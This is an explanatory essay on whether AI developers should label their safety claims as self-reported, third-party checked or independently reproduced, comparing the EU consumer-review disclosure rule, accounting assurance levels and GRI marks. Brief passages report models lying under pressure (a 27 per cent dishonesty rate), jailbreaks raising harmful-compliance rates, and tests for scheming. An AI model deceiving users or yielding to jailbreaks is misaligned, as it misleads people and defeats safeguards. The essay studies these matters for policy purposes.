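# Mandatory disclosure of verification status for AI safety claims

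## What a verification label is and why AI safety claims raise the question

AI developers publish claims about how safe their models are, such as that a model cannot help a novice build a weapon or that it rarely deceives its users. A verification label is a short note beside such a claim that shows who, if anyone, other than the developer has checked it, and how. EU consumer law requires traders who show customer reviews to state whether and how they ensure that the reviews come from real customers. It is an open question whether AI developers should have to make a similar disclosure about their safety claims.

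A sample safety claim in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of AI developers, is that a model "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". A developer could publish that sentence after biologists from an outside laboratory spent three weeks trying to get useful help out of the model, or after an employee ran a multiple-choice quiz overnight. A reader could not tell which had happened.

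Real documents usually give more than that, though often not enough. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model generally failed to offer instructions novel or complete enough to make attackers with low to medium resources significantly more capable. Google based this on its own tests and on outside ones. For chemical and biological risks, "third party evaluator(s)" worked through attack scenarios with the model and found that it might save time for technically trained people but had little, sometimes negative, value for others. Google did not name these evaluators, and the "(s)" leaves it unclear whether there was more than one. They also tested a similar earlier version of the model, not the one Google released. Readers therefore know that someone outside the company tested a version of the model, and roughly how, but not whom to ask about the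 results.

### Tests, system cards and outside evaluators

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The tests that matter most for safety look for capabilities that, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), could increase risks to public safety and security, such as help with weapons or advanced cyberattacks. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a scoring rule, so that different models (and people) can take the same test. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of expert-level multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 54 per cent on it, against a human baseline of 22 per cent. Red-teaming is a looser kind of evaluation, in which testers use any means they can think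 of to get harmful help from a model or break its safeguards.

A benchmark score has to be interpreted before it can support a safety claim. Google cautions that the knowledge its multiple-choice tests measure is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, so somebody has to judge what a score means for a real attacker. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) traces this process from measurement to public statement in eight release documents from four developers. A benchmark result may indicate an ability, the ability may matter for some threat, the threat may justify a threshold, and the threshold may trigger a safeguard that supports the decision to release. Every step involves uncertainty, and an outside checker may have examined only one of them.

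Most of these claims appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as publishers of system cards, while Google prefers "model cards" with separate safety documents. These cards began as short factual sheets about a trained model and its intended uses. They have since become more like a public case for releasing the model, although, as Samadi points out, the evidence that matters most to the release decision may stay inside the company.

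A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a model or reviews a developer's evidence. Some are specialists. METR measures how well models work autonomously, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. The British and US governments have their own testing bodies. System cards differ a good deal in how much they reveal about such work. One entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' dangerous-capability tests, names SecureBio as the outside evaluator for four biology evaluations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that other cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms or leave them unnamed, which makes it hard to follow up.

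### Four kinds of safety claim

The Grok 4.20 card is only eight pages long, yet it contains four kinds of claim that call for quite different evidence.

Claims about ability concern what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. xAI measured this before applying safeguards. The model did not exceed the best existing systems on a set of hacking challenges, and from this xAI concluded that the model did not substantially increase cybersecurity risk. An outsider could confirm the score and still reject that conclusion, because it rests on an argument about what the score implies.

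Claims about behaviour concern what a model tends to do. xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 27 per cent, down from 43 per cent for Grok 4, using a modified version of MASK, a set of questions used to compare a model's answers with and without pressure to lie. Some claims rest on less direct evidence. Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in Claude Mythos 5 based on its own automated assessment, then expected the same of Claude Fable 5 because the two products share an underlying model.

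Safeguard claims concern the protections that a developer places around an ability, such as training the model to refuse or filtering what users type. The results can depend heavily on the choice of test. On xAI's internal set of harmful requests, Grok 4.20 had a violation rate of zero, which rose to 1 per cent when the user added a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the refusals. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks a model to carry out openly malicious tasks, the rate was 30 per cent. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, argues that developers should report tests from both before and after safeguards are added. Either set alone can mislead, because the risk from a dangerous ability depends on how strong the protections around it are. The paper found that OpenAI's GPT-4o had high levels of both dangerous capabilities and compliance with harmful requests.

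Finally, some claims are about company procedure. xAI stated that it evaluated the model throughout training and gave outside evaluators an early snapshot. OpenAI announced that it monitors for risky actions whenever its model Astra is used agentically (to carry out tasks by itself). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* commits the company to involving external parties "where required or appropriate", wording so loose that a checker would first have to decide what counts as a breach. Testing a model cannot confirm claims like these, so someone has to see records or talk to staff. Brundage and colleagues note that outside assessors pay comparatively little attention to this side of a company.

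### Why readers cannot check for themselves

Developers have a motive to present their systems favourably and to disclose selectively. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges this limitation while defending the usefulness of model cards. Readers would worry less about the motive if they could test the claims, but mostly they cannot.

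Ordinary customers get the finished product with its safeguards on, so they can't measure what the model could do without them. The test itself may be private, like xAI's set of harmful requests. Some secrecy is legitimate, because a detailed account of how to misuse a model could help attackers. What developers do publish takes expertise to interpret and, increasingly, a long time to read. The system card that Zvi Mowshowitz works through in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) is 319 pages long. Brundage and colleagues write that even then, public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

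These obstacles affect different readers differently. A company that wants to buy an AI system would have to run its own evaluations, which only a few technically sophisticated firms can do well. Insurers need standardised data on risk before they can price cover, and some have excluded AI harms altogether because they lack it. Regulators have more leverage than either, and the British and American institutes have tested models before release, but governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts. Journalists can only ask for information. When Fortune (2025) enquired about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released without a model card, a spokesperson replied that the model had been through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". It is unclear from that phrase who ran the assurance evaluations. The spokesperson also said the missing documents were forthcoming,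 but they had not appeared a week later.

Outsiders can sometimes scrutinise a developer's safety claims. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues examined a published argument that a model was unable to scheme and found new concerns serious enough to affect its scope. They had a full argument to examine, which a one-line claim in a system card does not provide. Reviewers who have a developer's published reasoning may still ask for more than text. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's judgement on chemical and biological risk, calls for new tests developed with third parties and for independent risk assessments.

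### Three statuses and what each leaves open

A claim's verification status is whether anyone other than the claimant has checked it and, if so, who and how. Three grades cover most cases.

A self-reported claim rests only on the developer's own tests or statement. The claim may be accurate and the work behind it excellent, but readers cannot tell from the claim alone whether the developer ran the test as described, whether it left out less flattering results, or whether someone without a stake in the release would have read the results the same way.

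A claim is third-party checked when an outside body has reviewed the developer's evidence or run its own tests, with a stated scope. The scope matters because the term covers different activities, each with limits that the Frontier Model Forum describes. Reviewers who examine only the design of a test cannot catch mistakes made in running it. Those who examine the whole written argument for safety see how the safeguards are meant to work, which may differ from how they do work. Adversarial testers see the safeguards in operation, but their findings depend on their skill, and the worst attack may be discovered only after release.

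An independently reproduced claim is one that an outside body has confirmed by running the test itself, without relying on the developer's results. This removes many worries about error or selective reporting in that particular result. Reproduction is demanding because the outside body needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Even then, some variation will remain, since models do not give the same answer every time. Reproduction also does not fix a bad test. If a quiz measures general microbiology when it should measure the ability to make a weapon, a second laboratory will get the same irrelevant score. The three grades therefore do not simply rank claims from least to most trustworthy, since a thorough outside review of a weapons claim can be worth more than a flawless repetition of a weak benchmark.

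One document can contain claims with different verification statuses, sometimes within a paragraph. In its summary for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Two sentences later it rated the risk from automated AI research as low and added that external testing by METR had produced consistent findings. Going by that wording, the weapons judgement is self-reported and the research claim is third-party checked, so a single label for the whole document would misdescribe one of them. The reader also has METR's result only through Anthropic, and a developer's statement that somebody else checked its work is itself self-reported until the checker confirms it. This is much of the reason why it matters that the checker is named.

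Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for the activity of confirming whether a specific claim is true. A status label shows only that someone has attempted this, and by what means. It doesn't show that the claim is true, or that a true claim is good news. The outside evaluators who tested Gemini 3 Pro on radiological and nuclear risks rated its potential for misuse as "moderate", the second of four steps, but judged its answers too incomplete to give significant help. The correct label for that finding would be "third-party checked", which is not a seal of approval. Checks also miss things and go out of date. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and the same caution would apply to an outsider's check. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding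 can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems.

### Four rules that are easy to confuse

Proposals to make developers "verify" their safety claims can refer to any of four rules. The rules differ most clearly when nobody outside the developer's company has checked its claim.

| Rule | What it requires | What the developer of an unchecked claim may do |
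|---|---|---|
| Duty to state whether a claim was checked | Give the claim's verification status | Publish the claim with the label "self-reported" |
| Duty to have a claim checked | Obtain an outside check | Nothing, until someone has checked it |
| Ban on false claims of checking | Do not pretend that a check took place | Publish the claim and keep quiet about checking |
| Quality mark | Meet a set standard before using the mark | Publish the claim without the mark |

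Developers could meet a duty to state verification status without any outsider ever checking their claims, as long as they admitted it. That may disappoint people who want more testing, but the duty avoids a problem with compulsory checks, which require enough competent evaluators to carry them out. The Frontier Model Forum counts few such organisations. A ban on false claims is even easier to satisfy, because a developer can comply by saying nothing about verification, which leaves the reader of the weapons claim unsure whether anyone checked it. But the duty still needs the ban, since otherwise a developer could print "third-party checked" beside any claim.

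The quality mark differs in that someone has to decide what counts as safe enough before a developer can earn one. That decision is more contentious than recording who ran a test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that brings published evaluation results together in a common format, deliberately does not judge whether a score is adequate for safety, on the grounds that the answer varies with the jurisdiction and the use. A status label can likewise omit that judgment. A hospital could then see from the label that an outside laboratory reproduced a model's score, and decide for itself whether the score is good enough for its wards.

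## The EU rule on consumer reviews and what followed it

Since 2022, an EU rule has required businesses that display customer reviews to state whether anyone has checked them. Reviews resemble developers' AI safety claims in that readers cannot easily test them, and the business displaying them gains if readers believe them. The rule covers only reviews, and whether wider consumer law applies to claims about AI is a separate question. But it still offers several years of experience with mandatory disclosure, and much of that experience has been discouraging.

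### One duty and two bans

The rule is part of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (Directive 2005/29/EC), the EU's general law against misleading or aggressive selling. A directive binds governments, so each member state writes it into national law, and traders (businesses that deal with consumers) must follow that law.

Most of this directive requires case-by-case judgement. Under Article 7, for instance, a trader misleads by omission if it leaves out material information, meaning what an average consumer needs for an informed decision, and the omission is likely to change what the consumer decides. Annex I, however, is a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority does not need to show that they affected anybody's purchase.

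The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/2161* (2019), known as the Modernisation Directive, added one provision on reviews to Article 7 and two to the blacklist. Article 7(6) applies to any trader who gives consumers access to product reviews, including marketplaces and hotel search engines as well as shops. It treats as material "whether and how" the trader makes sure that reviewers really used or bought the product, so a trader may answer that it does not check. According to recital 47, part of the directive's explanatory preamble, a trader who does check should describe how the checks work, whether the site posts negative reviews as well as positive ones, and whether anybody sponsored them.

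Point 23b of Annex I bars a trader from stating that reviews come from people who used or bought the product unless it has taken "reasonable and proportionate steps" to check. One such step, according to the recital, is to ask reviewers for information that confirms the purchase. A trader can meet this standard and still publish a few fake reviews. The European Commission's *Implementation of Directive (EU) 2019/2161* (2024), a report on the directive's first two years, adds that the necessary effort grows with the risk. Accepting reviews only from buyers, or asking for proof of use, is a minimum. A site that sellers of fake reviews have targeted must do more, such as running software that looks for fakes.

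Point 23c bans traders from submitting false reviews or endorsements, commissioning other people to do so, or misrepresenting genuine ones in order to promote a product. Publishing positive reviews while deleting negative ones counts as manipulation, as does transferring a customer's "like" from one thing to something related. The ban applies regardless of what the website tells readers about whether or how it checks reviews.

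The Commission issued guidance on these provisions in December 2021. It does not bind the courts, but it affects how authorities read the law. *Turning Stars into Trust* (2025), a position paper from BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, summarises the guidance. The suggested checks include requiring registration, verifying email addresses, checking reviewers' IP addresses and detecting fraud automatically. Under the guidance, traders should also explain how they calculate average scores and make all this information easy for consumers to find and recognise.

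The guidance interprets point 23b much more broadly than its wording might suggest. Whether a trader has claimed that its reviewers are real customers depends on how an average consumer would understand the page. In the Commission's view, merely calling the entries "consumer reviews" may be enough, even if the page never uses the word "verified".

### One shop and three notices

Suppose an online shop sells kettles and lets anyone post a review without any checks. What the shop tells its visitors determines which provisions it has broken.

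If the page contains nothing about checking, the shop has left out information that Article 7(6) makes material. If the reviews appear under the heading "What our customers think", the shop may also have broken point 23b, because the Commission reads that heading as a claim that the reviews come from customers, and the shop has not checked that they do.

Now suppose the shop prints a notice beside the reviews: "Anyone can post here. We do not check whether reviewers have bought the product." The shop has complied with Article 7(6), because it has said whether it checks reviews and has no method to describe. Point 23b does not apply, so long as nothing else on the page suggests that the reviewers are customers. An AI developer does the equivalent when it labels a safety claim "self-reported".

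It is not certain that a shop can comply by admitting that it does not verify its reviews. The European Commission's 2024 report refers to minimum obligations that "all traders giving access to consumer reviews must meet", which, taken literally, would rule out that option. Authorities seem to have been less strict in practice. In a joint action on several Google services that ended in 2023, Google agreed to make clear that it does not verify the reviews on Google Hotels. The Commission does not report any promise by Google to start verifying them.

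In the third version, the shop prints "verified customer reviews". This breaks point 23b, whether or not the word "verified" influenced any buyer. The shop has also still not given the information that Article 7(6) requires. Point 23c would apply to any of the three versions if the owner had written some of the praise or removed the complaints.

A fourth shop might check every reviewer against its sales records but never say so. It also falls short of Article 7(6), even though its reviews deserve more trust than those of the other three, because the duty concerns what the trader discloses. An authority that enforces the duty strictly will sometimes pursue a business that checks its reviews without saying so, while leaving alone one that admits it doesn't check.

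### When the rule began and what a breach can cost

Member states had to pass national laws by 28 November 2021 and apply them from 28 May 2022. Only five notified the Commission of complete laws before the first deadline, and in January 2022 the Commission opened proceedings against the other 22. More than half of the member states finished after the rule was supposed to apply, and the last notified its law on 29 May 2024. In much of the EU, the rule therefore took effect later than the official date, which matters for measuring its effects.

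When authorities in several countries act together against a widespread breach, the directive requires national law to allow a maximum fine of at least 4 per cent of the trader's annual turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if nobody can establish the turnover. For other breaches, each country sets its own penalties. The European Commission lists maximums of 10 per cent of turnover in the Netherlands and Poland and 6 per cent in Belgium, while Latvia allows 4 per cent but never more than €300,000.

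By mid-2024 no authority had used the new cross-border fines. Some authorities told the Commission they would find the fines difficult to use. According to the report, this is because EU law has no clear procedure for coordinating the penalties, so two countries might punish a company twice for the same conduct.

### What France, Britain and the United States require

France adopted a similar rule before the EU did, in 2016, and it took effect in 2018. Article L111-7-2 of the French Consumer Code requires anyone who collects, moderates or publishes consumers' online reviews to state whether the reviews are checked and, if so, to describe the main features of the check. The French provision is more practical than the EU one in some respects, because it also requires a site to show the date of each review, tell rejected reviewers why it turned them down, and give businesses a free way to report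 a review they have reason to doubt.

Britain had left the EU before Article 7(6) was due to become national law, and it took a different approach. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 requires anyone who publishes reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake reviews and reviews that conceal a payment or other incentive. This duty applies whether or not the publisher claims to check its reviews, so a British shop cannot comply by disclosing that it does not check them.

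*Fake reviews* (2025), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), also covers genuine reviews that mislead. One example is "catalogue abuse", in which a trader merges the reviews of two products to improve the rating of one. Sharing reviews is more likely to be lawful if a buyer's experience of both products would be materially the same. The CMA applies the same test to old reviews of a product that has since changed. AI developers face a close equivalent when outside evaluators have tested an earlier version of a model, as happened with Gemini 3 Pro. It is sensible to ask there too whether the difference would matter to the person relying on the result.

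In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials has applied since October 2024. It prohibits businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, or using threats to suppress bad ones. It does not require them to tell readers whether they check that reviews are genuine.

The kettle shop that checks nothing would therefore stand in quite different positions:

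| Law | No statement about checking | Admits that it does not check | Falsely claims "verified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Article L111-7-2 | Breach | Complies | Breach |
| EU directive | Breach of Article 7(6), and perhaps of point 23b | Complies, if nothing else on the page implies real customers | Breach of point 23b and Article 7(6) |
| UK 2024 Act | Breach, because it took no steps | Breach, because it took no steps | Breach, because it took no steps and misled readers |
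| US review rule | No breach | No breach | Not on the rule's list, but the general ban on deceptive practices applies |

Only the French and EU laws require a business to tell readers if it does not verify its reviews. British law instead places a duty of care on publishers, and readers have to trust that publishers are fulfilling it.

### What investigators found on the websites

The largest check took place in 2021, before the EU rule applied, when authorities from 26 member states, Iceland and Norway examined 223 major websites, including shops, marketplaces, booking sites and search engines. The European Commission's *Protecting consumers from misleading reviews* announced in January 2022 that, on 144 of the sites, the authorities could not confirm that the trader was doing enough to ensure that reviews were authentic. The finding does not show that these sites carried fake reviews or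 lacked checks.

The authorities also found no information on 118 sites about how the trader prevents fake reviews, and none on 104 about how it collects and processes reviews. Of the 119 sites that did explain how reviews are collected and processed, 84 did so on the page with the reviews and 35 in the small print. Information about paid reviews was even rarer, with 176 sites neither mentioning a ban on them nor explaining how readers could recognise them.

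The authorities concluded that at least 55 per cent of the sites "potentially" violated the directive, and they had doubts about another 18 per cent. The announcement's headline omitted "potentially", as did BEUC when it cited the figure three years later. At the time, the directive contained a general requirement of truthful information but did not yet require sites to include a statement about checking reviews. The results are best read as describing the market just before that rule took effect.

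The main official evidence on what followed the rule is a study that the Commission ordered for its 2024 report. Researchers in ten member states used 85 shopping and travel websites as customers would and found reviews on 52. Half of those 52 gave some information about how they use and process reviews. They put it in their terms and conditions, which visitors reached through a link near the reviews or by scrolling to the bottom of the page. In a survey of 10,000 consumers in the same ten countries, 56 per cent said that at least sometimes they could not find out how a company collects its reviews and whether it makes sure they come from real customers.

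Article 7(6) does not prescribe the wording of the statement or its position on the page, and traders have used that freedom. A notice in the terms and conditions may be legally sufficient, but very few shoppers will see it. Likewise, very few readers would see a verification status deep in a 300-page system card.

Consumer organisations applied a stricter standard and found lower compliance. The German federation vzbv examined 30 providers in 2023, including Amazon, Ikea, Zalando and Google's local search. BEUC reports that 27 of them complied inadequately or not at all. Twenty-five gave consumers too little or no information about checks on where reviews came from. Another two provided this information but fell short on the details of their procedures and on the steps that point 23b requires. Vzbv found claims such as "100% real customer feedback" with little or no explanation. Some sites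 hid their explanations behind several clicks or in drop-down menus. Others imported star ratings from outside portals without telling consumers whether the portals' checks matched their own.

In the Netherlands, Consumentenbond looked at 11 shops and 6 review platforms in the same year. Most did not explain clearly how they process reviews. Only 5 of the 17 fully explained how they calculate a score, while 5 others gave very little information and 7 gave none. Seven gave no information about sponsored reviews. The Swedish Consumer Agency looked at 20 companies that published reviews in the insurance sector and found that almost all failed to indicate next to the reviews whether the writers were real customers.

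BEUC also cites its British member Which?, which reported in March 2023 that 25 per cent of the top 100 apps in the most popular categories on Google Play displayed fake reviews, as did 17 per cent on Apple's App Store. BEUC presents this as evidence that fakes persist despite the EU ban, but it cannot be direct evidence because Britain had left the EU before the ban took effect. Also, Which? counted fake reviews, while the German and Dutch groups mostly looked for missing explanations, so a website could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

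### Did the rule change anything?

The two official checks suggest no improvement, but they are hard to compare. In 2021, 47 per cent of sites gave no information about how they collect and process reviews, and in the later test the figure was 50 per cent. The first check covered 223 sites in 28 countries and the second only 52 in ten, with different investigators and a somewhat different question. The later sample may have contained worse sites. The rule may also have prompted some sites to add a notice, a change the figures don't show because nobody rechecked the same sites.

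Some countries adopted the rule a year or more late, which would have allowed a better test. Researchers could have compared websites in those countries with similar ones in countries that adopted it on time, to see whether statements about checking reviews appeared sooner where the rule was already law. None of these studies made that comparison. Most of the fieldwork also dates from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of what traders do now.

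The evidence supports a modest conclusion about compliance. About a year after the rule officially took effect, several investigators working separately found that many large websites had no statement an ordinary visitor would notice. The survey figure of 56 per cent is consistent with this, although it reflects what people could find, and some may have missed a notice that was there.

It is harder still to tell whether the rule reduced the number of fake reviews. The Commission's regular consumer surveys asked people whether they had at least sometimes seen reviews that did not seem genuine. In the 2021 edition 67 per cent said they had, and in the 2023 edition 69 per cent did. BEUC gives a figure of 66 per cent for 2025. These shares barely changed, but they are a poor measure of fraud because people don't suspect well-written fakes. Easily produced AI text may also have made fakes more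 common over the same years, which could hide a benefit from the rule.

Direct counts of fake reviews are no easier to use. Euroconsumers (2025), a group of national consumer organisations, reports that its Spanish member OCU analysed 6.5 million reviews on Amazon, TripAdvisor and Booking.com and found up to 8.5 per cent of them fake. BEUC, describing what appears to be the same research, says that up to 8.4 per cent of products on Amazon, 6.2 per cent of hotels on TripAdvisor and 2.1 per cent of those on Booking had fake reviews. Euroconsumers gives a share of reviews, while BEUC gives shares of products and hotels, so a hotel with one fake review among five hundred counts fully in BEUC's figures and hardly at all in Euroconsumers'. Both accounts use data from before the rule, and neither gives a matching OCU count for later years.

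Even if every site complied, shoppers might ignore the notices. BEUC cites British government research in which a banner about a site's efforts against misleading content had no statistically significant effect on what people chose.

### How a fake review gets a genuine "verified purchase" mark

Many websites go beyond a general notice and mark individual reviews as coming from a confirmed buyer, as Amazon does with its "verified purchase" label. Brokers, the businesses that organise fake reviews, get this label simply by having the reviewer buy the product.

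In 2020 the German testing organisation Stiftung Warentest published an account, retold by BEUC, of signing up undercover with several brokers. Becoming a reviewer often required only an Amazon account. The recruit picked a product from a list and, once the broker confirmed the choice, bought it with their own money. Because Amazon had a record of a real sale, it marked the review as a verified purchase. The broker reimbursed or paid the reviewer only after approving the review.

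Stiftung Warentest tested that last condition by submitting three-star ratings and critical comments. The agencies intervened in 63 per cent of cases. They asked for an upgrade to four or five stars for one review in four, and sometimes asked for changes to the negative remarks. A reviewer who refused could lose the money. The reviewers had only photos or an imaginary scenario to judge from for 21 per cent of the products.

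In Italy, the consumer organisation Altroconsumo identified the same arrangement on nine websites, in seven Facebook groups and in eight Telegram channels, and filed complaints in four cities in 2022. Its investigators found that websites refunded the purchase price through PayPal once the review was online.

The mark in these cases is accurate, since somebody did buy the kettle, but it gives the false impression that the buyer chose it freely and wrote what they thought. Article 7(6) and point 23b share this weakness, because both concern people who have "actually used or purchased the product", and the broker's recruit has. A marketplace that compares reviews with its sales records can truthfully describe its check and still display positive reviews that were paid for. The seller who ordered those reviews, however, falls under point 23c, which covers commissioning false reviews. In Britain,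 the CMA gives this practice as an example of what the law bans: asking consumers to buy an item and promising to reimburse them after a positive review.

Checking that reviewers bought the product makes each fake review more expensive and leaves a record that investigators can follow. Where no purchase is necessary, fakes are very cheap. Stiftung Warentest bought reviews for a shop that did not exist, at around €10 each or €99 for ten. The shop collected 49 reviews on Google, and only 11 of them later disappeared. Which? paid a broker less than £4 to promote an invented company, and 19 five-star reviews appeared on Facebook within five days.

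Still, a mark that certifies one easily documented fact encourages people to supply only that fact. It is also easy to document that an outside laboratory ran a test, and this can be true whether the laboratory examined the model thoroughly or spent an afternoon on a test that the developer picked because the model was sure to pass.

### Enforcement and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Authorities have mostly acted against fake or manipulated reviews, and much less often against failures to disclose whether reviews are verified. The Dutch consumer authority ACM fined an online store in 2022 for posting fake positive reviews and hiding negative ones. Its Polish counterpart UOKiK acted against companies that sold fake reviews in 2023, and ACM did the same in 2024. The Google Hotels commitment comes closest to enforcing the duty in Article 7(6). It ended with a clearer notice and no fine.

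A German court has found that traders may have to tell readers more than Article 7(6) lists. A company offering estate agents' services had advertised an average customer rating of 4.7 out of 5 with no further details. According to the European Commission, the Hamburg regional court ruled in 2022 that the number of reviews behind the average, and the period in which customers wrote them, were material information under the general part of Article 7. By the same reasoning, a benchmark percentage would seem incomplete without the number of questions and attempts behind it. As of mid-2024, the EU's Court of Justice had not ruled on the review provisions.

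Consumer organisations complain that authorities often do nothing. OCU filed a complaint in Spain in 2021 about fake reviews on Amazon, TripAdvisor and Booking.com, and Euroconsumers wrote in October 2025 that the authority had taken no follow-up action. Altroconsumo sent its findings on brokers to the Italian authority and had seen no result by March 2025, when BEUC published its paper. These are the complainants' own accounts, but they agree with the Commission's observation that there were few formal decisions under the 2019 changes.

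The Commission has also sought voluntary commitments from marketplaces. Eleven of them, including Amazon, eBay and AliExpress, signed a pledge in November 2023. They agreed either to accept reviews only from registered users who bought the product on the site, or to accept others and label them as non-verified, unless the marketplace takes reasonable measures against fakes. The label appears on the individual review, where a shopper will see it, and discloses the absence of a check, which traders rarely do voluntarily. The signatories promised to report to the Commission every six months. BEUC knew of no public information on whether they had kept their promises.

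BEUC wants Parliament and Council to tighten the law. It proposes that only verified users be allowed to post reviews, that traders be barred from sponsoring them, and that imported reviews meet the standards of the site that displays them. It also asks for the same wording on all websites, so that shoppers learn where to look for an explanation of the reviews, and for information about what the stars mean directly beside the rating. These last two requests address a problem investigators repeatedly found, which was that hardly anyone would notice the explanations sites already provided.

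On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing Directive 2005/29/EC with a regulation. The *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would repeal the directive but keep its substance, including the provisions on misleading omissions and the practices in Annex I. Because regulations apply directly to businesses, this would avoid the late and uneven national laws that followed the 2019 changes. The Commission's introduction to the proposal lists the subjects of the new rules, including dark patterns (manipulative website design), influencer marketing and addictive design. It does not list reviews, which suggests that the existing duty would continue in roughly its present form.

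Enforcement would change more. The Commission can itself enforce only provisions that apply directly, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes this as the real reason for switching to a regulation. Under the proposal, the Commission could investigate certain widespread breaches and impose fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The present rules leave enforcement to national authorities and require only that the maximum fine be at least 4 per cent of turnover in the countries concerned.

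The proposal also shows that the Commission is sometimes willing to prescribe the wording of a label. Influencers would have to clearly and prominently mark each paid communication with the term "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". That is much closer to what BEUC wants for reviews than anything in Article 7(6). Parliament and Council have yet to take positions on the proposal, and the regulation would apply 12 months after it enters into force. Until then, the national versions of the 2019 rule will continue to apply to websites that show reviews.

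## How other fields grade and label checking

The EU review rule lets each website describe its checks in its own words. Several other fields use fixed terms or marks, so readers only have to learn the system once. The systems differ most in how they treat a claim that nobody has checked. A few require the claimant to disclose this, most let the claimant say nothing, and a recent EU law on green labels bans the label.

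### Accounts and how far the accountant looked

A small company applying for a bank loan often has to show the bank its accounts. American professional standards divide the work an outside accountant may do on those accounts into named services, which vary greatly in how much work they involve. Suppose the company reports that customers owe it $2 million. In a compilation, the accountant puts the figure in the right place and reads the accounts for obvious mistakes, but does not test whether the debts exist. In a review, the accountant also questions the managers and looks for inconsistent figures, such as customer debts that grew by half while sales stayed flat. In an audit, the accountant may write to the customers to ask whether they owe the money.

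An accountant's report has to match the work done. After a compilation, the accountant gives no opinion and no assurance. A review gives "limited assurance", and the accountant says only that they know of no material change the accounts need. An audit gives "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute, and the auditor gives an opinion that the accounts are fair in all material respects.

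An accountant may also prepare the accounts without issuing a report. Each page must then normally state that "no assurance is provided", so a banker who receives only one page by email will still see the warning, unlike the shopper whose only notice about reviews is in the terms and conditions.

"Unaudited" is a less precise label. American listed companies publish quarterly accounts under it, even though an outside accountant must review the accounts before the company files them. The word is accurate, but readers can't tell from it that anyone reviewed the figures.

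EU law on listed companies' half-yearly accounts is more precise, and it comes very close to the duty proposed for AI developers. Under Directive 2004/109/EC, a company doesn't need to have these accounts audited or reviewed, but if it has done neither, it must say so in the report. If it has done either, it must reproduce the auditor's report in full. Under the same rule, an AI developer would have to print an outside evaluator's findings in full rather than just mention that they agreed with its own.

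Accountants can grade their work this finely partly because accounting rules already specify how a company should record a debt. AI safety has no equally settled definition of meaningful help with a weapon, so "reasonable assurance" about an AI safety claim would be much harder to define.

### Sustainability reports and the marks that disappeared

The closest precedent for the three proposed AI labels comes from the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which writes widely used guidelines for companies' reports on their environmental and social effects. From 2006, a company that followed the guidelines gave its report a letter, called an application level. A "C" required at least 10 of GRI's performance indicators and a "B" at least 20. For an "A", the company had to report on every core indicator or explain why it had left one out.

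The company also had to show who had assessed its letter grade. At minimum, it had to label the grade "self-declared". It could add "third-party checked" if an outside firm had given an opinion on the grade, or "GRI-checked" if GRI had examined the report. An unchecked grade therefore carried a visible label, much as an unverified AI safety claim would if marked "self-reported".

The weakness of these marks was that the checker confirmed only that a report contained enough disclosures for its letter grade, not that the disclosures were true. A reader who saw "third-party checked" could easily think that somebody had verified the pollution figures, when the checker had only compared the report with a list. A separate plus sign, as in "A+", indicated that someone outside the company had provided assurance on the report's contents.

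AccountAbility, a consultancy that also writes sustainability standards, pointed out in *Top Five Misconceptions about GRI Reporting* that a company could correctly earn an "A" without reporting any data, by stating that the data were not available. GRI said the letters gave no opinion on a report's quality or a company's performance. A commentary published by Reuters Events replied that a measure that looks like a quality mark, and that people use as one, becomes one whatever its designers intended.

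GRI dropped the letters in its next guidelines, G4, published in 2013. According to BSR, a sustainable-business network, most companies that used the letters thought the system had turned reporting into box-ticking. Because a longer list of indicators earned a higher letter, some companies disclosed indicators that hardly mattered to their business. Under G4, companies instead declared that a report was "in accordance with" the guidelines.

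GRI dropped the three checking marks along with the letter grades, since there was no longer a grade to check. None of these criticisms was aimed at the labels "self-declared" or "third-party checked", so the GRI episode is not good evidence that such labels fail. The criticisms also came from consultants and commentators, and nobody seems to have measured whether the marks misled investors. Still, labelling an AI weapons claim "third-party checked" without stating the scope of the check would repeat GRI's mistake if the third party had only confirmed that the system card had a section on weapons.

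GRI's current standards still require companies to report on checking, but in prose. A company must describe its policy on outside assurance. If its report has been assured, it must also explain what the assurer covered, the level of assurance and any limitations, and its relationship with the assurer. This is far more informative than a three-word mark but takes longer to read.

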